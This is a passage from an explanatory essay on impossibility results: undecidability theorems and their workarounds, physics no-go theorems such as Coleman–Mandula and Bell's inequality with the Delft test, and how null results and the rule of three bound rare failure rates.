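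A complete and consistent system could be used to build a guesser. The guesser would search for a proof or a disproof of "this program answers yes", then answer yes if it found a proof and no if it found a disproof. If the program does answer, the system can prove what it answers by tracing its finite run step by step, so a consistent system cannot prove the opposite. A reader told Aaronson that Kleene's 1967 textbook already contained much the same argument.

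Anyone can add an unprovable statement to the system as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves it in one line. The theorem therefore does not show that some truths are beyond all proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a common misunderstanding. But the larger system, if it is consistent, has unprovable statements of its own. The theorem does not apply to some weaker systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it. Alfred Tarski showed in 1948 that the same is true of elementary Euclidean geometry and of the arithmetic of real numbers, even with multiplication.

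### Rice's theorem

People want to know many things about a program besides whether it halts. Rice (1953), in *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, showed that a wide range of these questions are undecidable. He described each program by the set of whole numbers it outputs over all possible inputs. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its set of outputs has that property.

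A reduction from the halting problem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it outputs 7 for at least one input. Suppose such an algorithm existed. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a program r, only a few lines long, that ignores its own input, runs p on x without showing the result, and then outputs 7. Since r outputs 7 exactly when p halts on x, applying the algorithm to r would tell us whether p halts on x, without our having to run r. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in general.

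The same trick works for every other property P. Suppose the empty set lacks P, and let g be a program whose set of outputs has P. Let r run p on x and then do whatever g does. If p halts, r has the same outputs as g, so its set of outputs has P; otherwise r has no outputs, so its set of outputs lacks P. If the empty set has P, the argument works for the opposite property instead, which is enough because an algorithm that decides one property also decides the other.

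Rice's own proof took another route, which shows more clearly why no such algorithm exists. A computer can confirm that a program outputs 7 by running it on all inputs in rotation until a 7 appears. Rice proved that if an algorithm can confirm a property in every case where it holds, and at least one program has it, then the set of all whole numbers must have it too. Roughly, this is because the confirmation comes after a finite time, when the program has produced only finitely many outputs and might still go on to produce all the other whole numbers. Reading the program's text does not get around this. An algorithm that decided P could confirm both P and its opposite, so the set of all whole numbers would have both, which is impossible.

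Rice's theorem, which people also cite in arguments about proving AI systems safe, covers only semantic properties, which concern what a program does rather than how its text is written. For a property to qualify, two programs with the same set of outputs must either both have it or both lack it. Program length doesn't qualify, since adding a comment makes a program longer without changing its outputs, and anyone can find the length by counting characters. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input, which anyone can find out by running it for that many steps.

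A property that Rice's theorem does not cover can still be undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches its tenth line depends on how the program is written, so the theorem does not apply. But a programmer could rearrange any program so that it reaches line ten exactly when it halts, so a test for reaching line ten would solve the halting problem.

### Equations and materials

Mathematicians have used reductions to prove that some questions that do not mention programs are also undecidable. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. According to *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026), this problem, the tenth on his list, was part of his hope of mechanizing all of mathematics.

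With one unknown, the task is easy because any whole-number solution must divide the constant term (if that is not zero), which leaves finitely many candidates. With more unknowns, even short equations can have enormous solutions. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049. A computer can try all combinations in order of size and will find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, just as running a program to see whether it halts gives no answer if it never does.

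Davis suspected that the resemblance was exact, and that equations can describe every listable set. A set of numbers is listable if some program prints its members one after another, perhaps forever. An equation describes a set if it contains a letter a and has a solution exactly when a belongs to the set. For example, a = (x + 2)(y + 2), with x and y among 0, 1, 2 and so on, describes the numbers that are not prime, starting with 4. Sun (2026), in *Ten unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers*, recalls that Yuri Matiyasevich proved Davis's hypothesis in 1970, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson about equations with unknowns in the exponents.

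If every program is numbered, a computer can list the programs that halt by running all of them in rotation and printing the number of each one that stops. By Matiyasevich's theorem, there is therefore an equation with a parameter a that has a solution exactly when program number a halts. An algorithm of the kind Hilbert wanted would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. There is also no general way to compute how far to search before giving up on an equation, since searching that far would settle whether it has a solution. Sun has now proved that the question is undecidable even for equations with ten unknowns.

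The answer depends on which numbers may serve as solutions. The equation 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers, so undecidability in one case does not automatically carry over to the other. Whether any algorithm works for fractions stayed open until 2026, when OpenAI proved that none does. The usual strategy is to find an equation that singles out the whole numbers among the fractions, but OpenAI's proof did not supply one, and it gave no limit on the number of unknowns. *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* (Sun, 2026) uses parts of the proof to show that 48 unknowns are enough for undecidability. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) reports that mathematicians now know how to single out the whole numbers too, and extends the result to numbers such as a + b√2, where a and b are fractions. If all real numbers may serve as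 solutions, however, Tarski's algorithm decides every case, so allowing more solutions can make the problem easier.

In physics, a material's spectral gap is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest energy state to the next one. Whether a gap remains as the material gets larger affects how it behaves near absolute zero. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a gap remains from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles. They translated each program into an imaginary material whose particles sit on an endless square grid and whose lowest energy state encodes the program's run. Whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program halts.

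The result holds only for an infinite grid. For a finite piece of material, a computer can in principle calculate the energy levels. But no general rule can determine how large a piece must be to show whether the infinite grid has a gap, because the gap may appear or vanish only at a size that depends on when some program stops. The imaginary materials are also far more complicated than real ones, since each particle has an enormous number of possible states. Physicists can therefore still settle the question for particular materials, and have done so for many.

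### What an algorithm can still do

These theorems rule out a single algorithm that answers every case of a problem, but for each individual case, some algorithm gives the right answer. For any one program, either the algorithm that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable. Turing observed that people might be able to calculate as many digits of an uncomputable sequence as they like, "but not by a uniform process", because they would eventually need a new idea. Rice likewise expected special methods to exist for particular functions.

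One way to use this freedom is to restrict the programming language. Lipton gives the example of programs whose loops all run a fixed number of times, which must halt. But any language that guarantees halting also excludes some programs that always halt, as another diagonal argument shows. Suppose that every program in a language halts, and number those that turn one whole number into another. An ordinary program can take a number n, run program number n on it and add 1 to the result. This program always halts, but for every n, its output on n differs from that of program number n, so nobody can write it in the restricted language.

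Limiting the memory also makes the halting problem decidable. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without new input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Every real computer has limited memory, but even 125 bytes (1,000 bits) allow 2<sup>1000</sup> states, a number with 302 digits, so waiting for a repeat is hopeless in practice. The theorem about unlimited memory is therefore a better guide to what programmers face.

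The most productive option has been to let a checker answer "don't know". A checker that always gives this answer is correct but useless, and much better ones are possible. Every correct checker must answer "don't know" on infinitely many inputs, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could store the missing answers in a table and obtain a full decider. Every such checker can therefore be improved without limit. Research on program analysis has largely taken this approach.

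Termination provers try to prove that programs halt by finding a quantity that falls with every pass through a loop and cannot fall below zero. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for instance, repeatedly replaces the pair a, b with b and the remainder of a divided by b. The remainder is always smaller than b, so the second number shrinks until it reaches zero and the method stops. If the prover finds no such quantity, it can't determine whether the program halts. Lipton mentions TERMINATOR, a system Byron Cook worked on at Microsoft, which had good success in determining whether a program could hang the operating system.

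Other tools check for errors by calculating with approximations. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory in 1977. The tool may keep only a range that contains every possible value of a variable, instead of following each value. If a program uses i to pick an item from a list numbered 0 to 99, and the tool finds that i always lies between 0 and 99, the program never reaches outside the list. Such an analysis is sound, which means it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, but it can raise false alarms. Suppose x lies between −10 and 10 and the program takes the square root of x times x. A tool that treats the two factors as unrelated calculates a range from −100 to 100 for the product and warns about the square root of a negative number, although x times x is never negative. Engineers can reduce false alarms by adapting the approximation to one family of programs. In 2003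 the analyser Astrée, adapted in this way, proved that the main flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of a class of errors that includes division by zero.

### Easy programs and strange tilings

Successes like these led Lipton to play down the halting problem. He accepts that it is unsolvable in general, but points out that most real programs are written so that it is often easy to see that they halt. He suggests that the problem may be solvable for most of the examples people care about.

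One reader replied under Lipton's essay that this is because people mostly write programs they understand. With a general decider, they would write other kinds. A program of a few lines can search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, and it eventually halts after finding one. A similar program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it runs forever. A decider would have settled both questions without any new mathematics. Lipton's observation is therefore right about the software that engineers write today, but that software is not a representative sample of possible programs, partly because the theorem rules out a general decider.

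A mathematician who works on tilings objected for a different reason, writing that people in the field regularly run into undecidability. Their basic question is whether copies of a given finite set of shapes can cover the whole plane without gaps or overlaps, and no algorithm can answer it for every set. The mathematician conceded that most sets are easy (squares obviously work and circles obviously do not), but argued that the theorem guarantees that strange ones exist.

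The reasoning goes back to the logician Hao Wang, who studied square tiles with coloured edges that must match. In 1961 he conjectured that any set of tiles that can cover the plane can also do so periodically, by repeating one rectangular block. If that were true, an algorithm could decide every case by trying to fill larger and larger squares. It would eventually reach either a square that is impossible to fill, which shows that the tiles cannot cover the plane, or a repeatable block, which shows that they can. So if the tiling question is undecidable, there must be an aperiodic set of tiles, meaning one that can cover the plane but never periodically.

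Robert Berger proved in 1966 that the question is undecidable. His proof included the first aperiodic set, which had more than 20,000 tiles, so it is a slight overstatement to say that undecidability predicted such sets. But the link that Wang had found gave mathematicians a reason to look for them, and much simpler examples soon followed. In the 1970s Roger Penrose found aperiodic sets of only two shapes, and in 2023 a group that included the amateur David Smith announced a single aperiodic shape, the "hat".

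The mathematician who studies tilings also credited aperiodic shapes with overturning the belief that ordered matter must be periodic. In 1982, Dan Shechtman examined an alloy of aluminium and manganese and unexpectedly found that its atoms were arranged in an ordered pattern that did not repeat. Many crystallographers refused to believe him at first. Penrose's tilings helped to persuade them by showing that such an arrangement was at least geometrically possible.

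## No-go theorems in physics: which assumption gives way

Unlike the theorems about algorithms, no-go theorems in physics rest partly on assumptions about nature. These assumptions can turn out to be wrong, as the conservation of parity did. When a no-go theorem rules out something physicists want, they can give up the goal or look for an assumption that fails. They often agree that the proof is correct but disagree about which to do.

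The philosopher Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides a no-go theorem into five parts. The first is the goal, which is what physicists would like to achieve. The second is the framework in which the argument is set, which may be pure mathematics, an existing theory or a general model of many possible theories. The third and fourth are the physical assumptions made within the framework and the mathematical structures that represent them. The fifth, which some theorems lack, is background physics, meaning well-supported claims that are not used in the derivation but that the result must not contradict. The theorem proves that these parts are inconsistent, so at least one must be given up, but the proof does not determine which.

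Faced with a no-go theorem, physicists have often given up the goal, because it is the one part that nobody has established yet. They can instead reject a physical assumption or a piece of background physics. Some of these, such as the conservation of energy, have strong evidence behind them, while others serve only to make the proof work. Physicists can also change the framework, since a result proved in one theory may not hold in another. Finally, the mathematics may be too narrow. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that simulations replacing space with a grid of points cannot reproduce particles like the neutrino. Physicists later got around this by giving the grid an extra dimension.

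Dardashti thinks the mathematics deserves more attention than it gets. Theorems often leave their mathematical structures unstated, and nobody can list all the alternatives to them. He concludes that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because they show possible ways to reach the goal. His main example comes from particle physics in the 1960s.

### Two kinds of symmetry

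The laws of nature stay the same if someone moves a laboratory, turns it or sets it in steady motion. These are symmetries of space and time. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another without moving anything. For example, the strong force treats protons and neutrons alike, so in 1932 Werner Heisenberg described a symmetry that turns one into the other.

A theory can always have both kinds of symmetry side by side, so that exchanging the particles and moving the laboratory gives the same result in either order. Physicists hoped for a closer combination in which the order matters, partly because the neutron is about 0.14 per cent heavier than the proton. A particle's energy and momentum determine its mass, so if exchanging a proton for a neutron leaves both unchanged, the two particles must have equal masses. A symmetry that mixed the exchange with shifts in space and time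 might have explained why their masses differ.

They also wanted to unify the many particles that experimenters were discovering. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman had arranged these in families whose members differ in charge but have the same spin, including a family of eight with spin 1/2 and a family of ten with spin 3/2. A larger symmetry called SU(6) joined these two families into one. SU(6) mixed the two kinds of symmetry, since spin belongs to the symmetries of space and time, but it ignored relativity. Attempts to find a version that respected relativity failed, and physicists began to prove that none exists.

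William McGlinn published the first of these theorems in 1964. He assumed that the combined symmetry contains only the operations of the spacetime and internal symmetries, and that rotations and changes of velocity do not affect the internal operations. It follows that shifts in space and time do not affect them either, so the two symmetries must be independent of each other. The argument is purely mathematical and does not depend on any particular theory of particles.

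The first assumption was unnecessarily strict. In 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh allowed any larger symmetry built from a finite number of basic operations, and found four possible cases. One leads back to McGlinn's result. The other three might allow a real mixture mathematically, but O'Raifeartaigh argued that they make no physical sense. One of them, for instance, needs more than four independent directions in which to shift things, but space and time provide only four.

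In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula instead studied symmetries of the S-matrix, which gives the probabilities of all possible outcomes when particles collide. This let them drop the restriction to finitely many basic operations, but they needed new physical assumptions, including that only finitely many types of particle exist below any given mass, that particles affect each other at almost all energies, and that the outcomes vary smoothly with energy and angle. They concluded that internal symmetries must act independently of those of space and time.

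Roughly, the argument relies on the link between symmetries and conservation laws. When two particles collide, conservation of energy and momentum determines almost everything except the angle at which they fly apart. A symmetry that mixed with space and time would add another conserved quantity, which would allow only certain angles. But if the probability of scattering varies smoothly with angle and is zero at almost every angle, it is zero at all of them, and the particles never scatter.

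### How supersymmetry escaped

The Coleman–Mandula theorem ended most of the search, yet within seven years three groups had found symmetries of the kind it forbade. According to Dardashti, none of them was trying to evade the theorem, and none of their first papers mentioned it. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow wanted to explain parity violation. Dmitry Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkiv were trying to explain the neutrino, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending an idea from string theory to four dimensions.

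The loophole was in an assumption that Coleman and Mandula had not listed. They represented symmetries by a Lie algebra, the standard structure for this, in which two operations A and B combine through the difference AB − BA. The three groups used a graded Lie algebra, in which some operations combine through the sum AB + BA instead. The new operations turn particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons, into particles with whole-number spin, and vice versa. They amount to shifts in space and time when applied in suitable pairs. The resulting symmetry, called supersymmetry, puts particles of different spin into one family, as physicists had wanted. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the 1950s, but the three groups used them without realizing it. Wess and Zumino noticed the conflict with the theorem only in a second paper, where they explained how to resolve it in a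 footnote.

In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Hossenfelder (2010) uses this loophole to illustrate her point that "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". The loophole does not show that nature is supersymmetric, and experiments have found none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. The history gives only limited support to the idea of "go theorems", since the theorem did not lead anyone to supersymmetry. It became a guide afterwards, when Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius repeated the analysis with graded algebras in 1975 and found that supersymmetry is essentially the only addition these algebras allow.

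### Von Neumann's proof and its critics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden variable theory adds facts about each particle that determine the result, so the probabilities reflect ignorance, as they do with a shuffled deck of cards. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that was widely taken to show that no such theory can reproduce quantum mechanics.

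The proof assumes that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule even when nobody can measure the two quantities together. Von Neumann also applied the rule to a collection of particles whose hidden variables are all the same. In such a collection, every quantity has a single definite value, which equals its average, so the values have to add too.

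An electron's spin shows why definite values cannot satisfy the rule that the value of a sum equals the sum of the values. In suitable units, measuring the spin along the x direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it along the y direction. Quantum mechanics represents the sum of the two by a measurement along the diagonal between them, multiplied by √2, so measuring the sum always gives +√2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to 2, 0 or −2.

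The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed, "without justification, a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven". The rule he assumed holds for quantum states, but he gave no reason why it should hold once the hidden variables are fixed. *Grete Hermann* (2008) records that hardly anyone took notice of her objection, and physicists went on citing the proof. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden variable theory, in which a wave guides particles along definite paths, but in 1963 Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's answer as "rather decisive".

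In 1966, John Bell made an objection similar to Hermann's, and this time physicists listened. He later called von Neumann's proof "not merely false but *foolish*". Measuring spin along x, along y and along the diagonal requires three different arrangements of the apparatus, and only one is possible at a time, so the three results need not add up in each individual case. *The Depth and Breadth of John Bell's Physics* describes models Bell constructed that give a single particle a definite spin in every direction. In these models, averages need to add only for quantities that can be measured together.

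In *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, Bub (2010) defends the proof and points out that von Neumann knew about the problem with sums. The energy of an electron in an atom is the sum of one term that depends on its momentum and another that depends on its position. Physicists measure this energy from the frequency of the light the atom emits, not by measuring the two terms and adding them. Von Neumann therefore used the averages to define such a sum. On this reading, he proved that a hidden variable theory cannot keep the usual match between physical quantities and the mathematical objects that represent them in quantum mechanics.

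Bohm's theory does break this match. A particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet a measurement of its momentum finds it moving left or right, because the measurement changes the wave that guides it. What physicists call measuring the momentum does not reveal a momentum the particle already had. Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), also thinks that Bell's attack on the proof fails, but Mermin and Schack, in *Homer nodded* (2018), still saw a "surprising oversight" in the proof.

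This is partly a dispute about what von Neumann meant. Both sides accept the mathematics, and *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* places the flaw in the inference from the theorem to the impossibility of hidden variables. Hermann and Bell were right to criticize that step. Bub defends the theorem by reading it as supporting a narrower conclusion than the one physicists had cited for thirty years.

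### Bell's inequality

In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can instantly affect another far away. Bell wondered whether every hidden variable theory must have this feature, and in 1964 he proved that every one that matches quantum mechanics does. The simplest version of his result is the CHSH inequality, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969.

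A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Each of them chooses between two settings of a measuring device, numbered 0 and 1, and gets the result +1 or −1. Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's results for her two settings, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. Over many runs, they calculate the average product of their results for each pair of settings and combine the four averages:

$$S=\langle a_0b_0\rangle+\langle a_0b_1\rangle+\langle a_1b_0\rangle-\langle a_1b_1\rangle$$

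Suppose that the particles leave the source with hidden variables that determine all four results, and that Bob's choice cannot influence Alice's result or the other way around. For a single pair of particles, the sum is then

$$a_0(b_0+b_1)+a_1(b_0-b_1)$$

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, it is the other way around. Either way, the expression is 2 or −2, so its average cannot exceed 2. This bound still holds if the hidden variables determine only probabilities, because random results are a mixture of definite ones.

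Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products in each run. Combining averages from different runs makes sense only if their choices are independent of the hidden variables. Otherwise the source could send one kind of pair when they will both choose 0 and another kind when they will both choose 1.

Quantum mechanics allows the particles to be in a joint state, called an entangled state, for which the average product is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. Let Alice measure at 0° or 90° and Bob at 225° or 135°. The first three pairs of directions are 135° apart (going the shorter way around), which gives an average of about 0.707. The last pair is 45° apart and gives −0.707. Hence

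$$S=4\times\frac{1}{\sqrt2}=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$$

The conflict appears only at some angles. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (Cuffaro, 2015) restates a simple model of Bell's in which each pair carries a random direction. Alice gets +1 if her setting points within 90° of that direction, and Bob gets −1 if his does. The model agrees with quantum mechanics whenever the settings are parallel, opposite or at right angles. But at 45° the model gives opposite results in 75 per cent of runs, while quantum mechanics predicts them in about 85 per cent. With the settings above, the model reaches exactly 2.

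### The test in Delft

Experiments had found values above 2 for decades, but each left a loophole. If the two stations are too close together, a signal could carry one station's setting to the other in time to affect the result. If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they catch may not be typical. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once.

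The team used single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart on the campus of Delft University of Technology. Each electron emitted a photon towards a third station, where a particular pattern of detections showed that the electrons were entangled. This happened only a few times an hour, but the team could use these detections to select which runs to count, independently of the measurement settings, and the devices gave a result in every one of those runs. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the diamonds. Choosing a setting and reading out the spin took less time than that, so no signal from one diamond could arrive in time to affect the result at the other.

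In 245 runs over 220 hours, the Delft team measured S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If Bell's assumptions held, the probability of a violation at least this large would be at most 3.9 per cent, even if the devices stored information from earlier runs. This is modest evidence by itself. But *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), which reports the team's second run, notes that two other groups violated a related inequality with photons within three months of the first.

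### What Bell's theorem leaves open

These experiments confirm the predictions of quantum mechanics, so one of Bell's assumptions must be false. Bohm's theory drops locality, the assumption that distant choices have no influence on local results. The influences in his theory cannot carry messages, so they do not conflict with any observation.

Another option is to drop freedom of choice by supposing that some common cause links the hidden variables to the measurement settings. Del Santo and Gisin (2026) report in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, a review of later no-go theorems, that quantum mechanics still conflicts with locality if the choices of settings have even an arbitrarily small degree of independence, so a slight link is not enough. Few physicists like this option, because the same reasoning could explain away the result of almost any controlled experiment.

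The derivation also assumes that each measurement has one result, which is false in the many-worlds interpretation. It uses ordinary probability theory too, but Dardashti mentions proposals to allow negative probabilities. Anyone who adopts such a proposal still has to explain what a negative probability means.

Many physicists, including the Delft team, say that the experiments rule out "local realism", which suggests that someone could keep locality by giving up realism, the idea that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. Laudisa (2013) argues in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* that realism is not a separate assumption. When Alice and Bob measure along the same direction, they always get opposite results. If neither measurement affects the other, the results must have been fixed at the source, so locality already implies definite properties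 in this case. In the general case, the inequality follows even if the hidden variables determine only probabilities, so giving up realism alone does not save locality. Del Santo and Gisin also call the phrase "local realism" potentially misleading.

Which assumption to give up also depends on the goal. Cuffaro distinguishes finding a theory of nature from building a machine that produces the same statistics. An engineer can connect the two halves of the machine with a cable, and Del Santo and Gisin report that two ordinary bits of communication per run are enough to imitate a pair of entangled two-state particles.

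### Theorems after Bell

One way to keep hidden influences is to suppose they travel faster than light but at a finite speed. With two parties, such a theory can reproduce every quantum prediction without allowing messages to travel faster than light. Two-party experiments could therefore only raise the minimum speed of the influences, which is now at least thousands of times the speed of light.

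Del Santo and Gisin explain how a theorem with four parties does better. Alice measures first, then Debbie, then Bob and Charlie so nearly together that no influence can pass between them. The theory then implies that a certain combination of averages is at most 7, while quantum mechanics predicts about 7.2. No term in this combination involves both Bob and Charlie. If Charlie waited, the influence could reach him, and the terms without him would have their quantum values. Those terms must have the same values when he doesn't wait, unless he can send the others a message by waiting. The same goes for Bob, so the total must be about 7.2. Any such theory therefore either contradicts quantum mechanics or allows messages faster than light. Nobody has done the experiment, although it seems feasible.

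Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph asked whether a quantum state is part of reality or only a summary of what someone knows. If it is a summary, two different quantum states may sometimes describe the same underlying reality. Suppose two separate sources each prepare a particle in one of two such states, which makes four possible combinations. The three physicists found a joint measurement with four possible results, each impossible for a different combination. But the underlying reality of the two particles would sometimes be compatible with all four combinations, so the measurement would sometimes give a result that quantum mechanics forbids for the combination prepared. The argument assumes that the underlying realities of separately prepared particles are independent, and some models avoid its conclusion by dropping this assumption.

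Quantum mechanics normally uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Marc-Olivier Renou and colleagues proved that a version with only real numbers cannot reproduce certain correlations in a network with two independent sources, and experiments have confirmed the predictions of the complex version. Critics accept the proof but question the rule it assumes for combining independent systems. A real-number theory with a different rule might still work, so the dispute is about whether independence requires the usual rule.

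### Do these theorems postpone the real work?

Laudisa thinks the search for no-go theorems has become an industry in which researchers avoid the harder task of saying what the world would be like if quantum mechanics were true. Physicists usually value a no-go theorem's generality, but he considers it a weakness because a theorem about all conceivable theories can miss the few that people have developed.

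Laudisa's best example is Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner's theorem that no extra information can improve on the predictions of quantum mechanics. The theorem assumes that this information is accessible at any time. In Bohm's theory, the extra information is the particles' positions, which are only partly accessible. The theorem therefore does not apply to Bohm's theory, which Laudisa considers the only serious candidate.

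Laudisa is less convincing about a theorem of Nicolas Gisin's. According to relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events came first. Suppose that hidden variables determine all results, and that whoever measures second may be influenced by the other's setting. Alice's result cannot depend on Bob's setting for an observer who sees her measure first, but it may for one who sees Bob measure first. Since both observers must agree on her result, it cannot depend on his setting. By the same argument, his result cannot depend on hers. The theory is therefore local, and Bell's theorem rules it out. Laudisa objects that the hidden variable was local from the beginning, despite being called "nonlocal".

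Oldofredi (2019) replies in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* that it would be absurd for the first result to depend on a choice nobody has made yet. The rest follows from relativity, so the argument is not circular. This seems right, since a proof by contradiction is supposed to show that its assumptions lead to something already excluded. Gisin's theorem also shows that Bohm's theory cannot satisfy relativity in the usual way without substantial changes.

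Oldofredi sides with Laudisa on a theorem by David Malament, which many philosophers read as proof that relativistic quantum theory cannot be about particles. Malament showed that, under four plausible conditions, the probability of detecting a particle in any limited region of space is zero. Oldofredi objects that the theorem equates a particle's position with the result a position measurement would give. In Bohm's theory the two can differ, and versions of it for quantum fields do describe particles. These versions violate Malament's condition that distant measurements do not affect each other, but they still do not allow messages faster than light.

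Bell's own work fits neither side perfectly. He came to his theorem by studying Bohm's theory, which is the kind of definite proposal Laudisa wants people to start from. But the theorem covered every local theory, including those nobody had thought of.

### Haag's theorem as a guide

Some no-go theorems rule out methods that physicists use successfully. To calculate what happens when particles collide, physicists commonly split the energy into one part for free particles, which don't affect each other, and another for their interaction. This method, called the interaction picture, assumes that free and interacting particles share the same set of possible states. Rudolf Haag showed in 1955 that, under the usual assumptions of relativistic quantum field theory, this implies that the interacting particles are free too. The method should therefore predict that colliding particles don't affect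 each other, yet it has produced some of the most accurate predictions in science.

Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, argue that philosophers have worried too much about Haag's theorem. They compare the assumptions of a no-go theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination fails, and the list of assumptions shows which dials could be turned. Physicists often change an assumption without much thought when they make a calculation manageable, for instance by ignoring very high energies, which breaks the exact relativistic symmetry that the theorem requires. More rigorous methods replace the interaction picture. They construct the incoming and outgoing particles from the full interacting field and require only that the collision probabilities be correct.

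Their model for this reading is a theorem about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few fairness conditions. In the 1990s the US Forest Service still had to choose a plan for part of the Shoshone National Forest in a way that local industries, an oil company and government bodies would accept. The plans had a natural order, which can rule out the sets of rankings that Arrow's proof relies on. If everyone prefers plans closer to their own favourite along the same scale, and the number of voters is odd, one plan beats every other in a majority vote.

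Freeborn and colleagues contrast both cases with Bell's theorem, whose assumptions people treat as nearly untouchable. The difference may be mainly in how much physicists would have to give up. The interaction picture is a convenience, so they lose little by replacing it, but to get around Bell's theorem they must reject something that many of them believe about the world. The claim that Haag's theorem guided physicists to the better methods is also doubtful, because Harry Lehmann, Kurt Symanzik and Wolfhart Zimmermann published one of the main ones in 1955, the same year as Haag's theorem.

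## Null results: how experiments show that something is absent

A null result is evidence against an effect only to the extent that the experiment was likely to detect the effect if it existed. With a few assumptions, researchers can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What a failed search is worth

Suppose biologists want to know whether a rare newt lives in a certain pond. Based on the habitat, they think there is a 50% chance that it does. They search the pond and find no newts. Let p be the probability they gave to the newt's presence before the search, and d the probability that the search would find newts if there were any. Assume that nobody mistakes another animal for the newt.

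The search can come up empty in two ways. Either newts live there and the biologists missed them, which has probability p(1 − d), or there are none, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' rule gives the probability that newts are present after all:

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Biologists who net the whole pond on several spring nights might have a 95 per cent chance of detecting newts if any are present (d = 0.95). If the prior probability that newts are present is 50 per cent (p = 0.5), finding none lowers that probability to about 5 per cent. Someone who glances at the water from the bank might have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting them (d = 0.1). That person could also truthfully report "no newts found", but the result would lower the probability only to 47 per cent.

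In principle, 29 independent glances that find no newts are as good evidence of absence as one thorough search, because the chance that every glance misses newts that are there is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, just under 0.05. But if the newts spend the day at the bottom, every glance fails for the same reason, and thirty glances are little better than one. The starting probability, p, matters too. If a reliable witness saw newts last year and p is 0.99, even a thorough search that finds none leaves an 83 per cent probability that newts are present.

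Physicists had good reason not to treat their long failure to detect neutrinos as evidence against Pauli's proposal that they existed. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1934 that neutrinos hardly ever interact with matter, so the probability of detecting one was close to zero in every experiment of the time.

### The rule of three

Engineers and doctors often need to know how rare a failure is when they have not seen one. Suppose that a failure has the same probability q in each of n independent trials. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this probability to 5 per cent:

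$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small q, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is below about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were any higher, the chance of at least one failure in those trials would have been more than 95 per cent.

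Very low rates therefore take a lot of testing to demonstrate. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can run the three billion hours of test flights needed to show this, so engineers also have to argue from the system's design.

The limit also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Suppose a car's brakes work in 3,000 test stops on dry roads but fail in 5 per cent of stops on ice. If one stop in ten is on ice, the driver faces a failure rate of at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Likewise, passing thousands of tests does not establish a limit for an AI system whose users ask for things the testers never tried. The limit can also be too low if the trials repeat the same situations. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations run a hundred times each, they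 may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which give a limit of about 10 per cent.

### The missing ether wind

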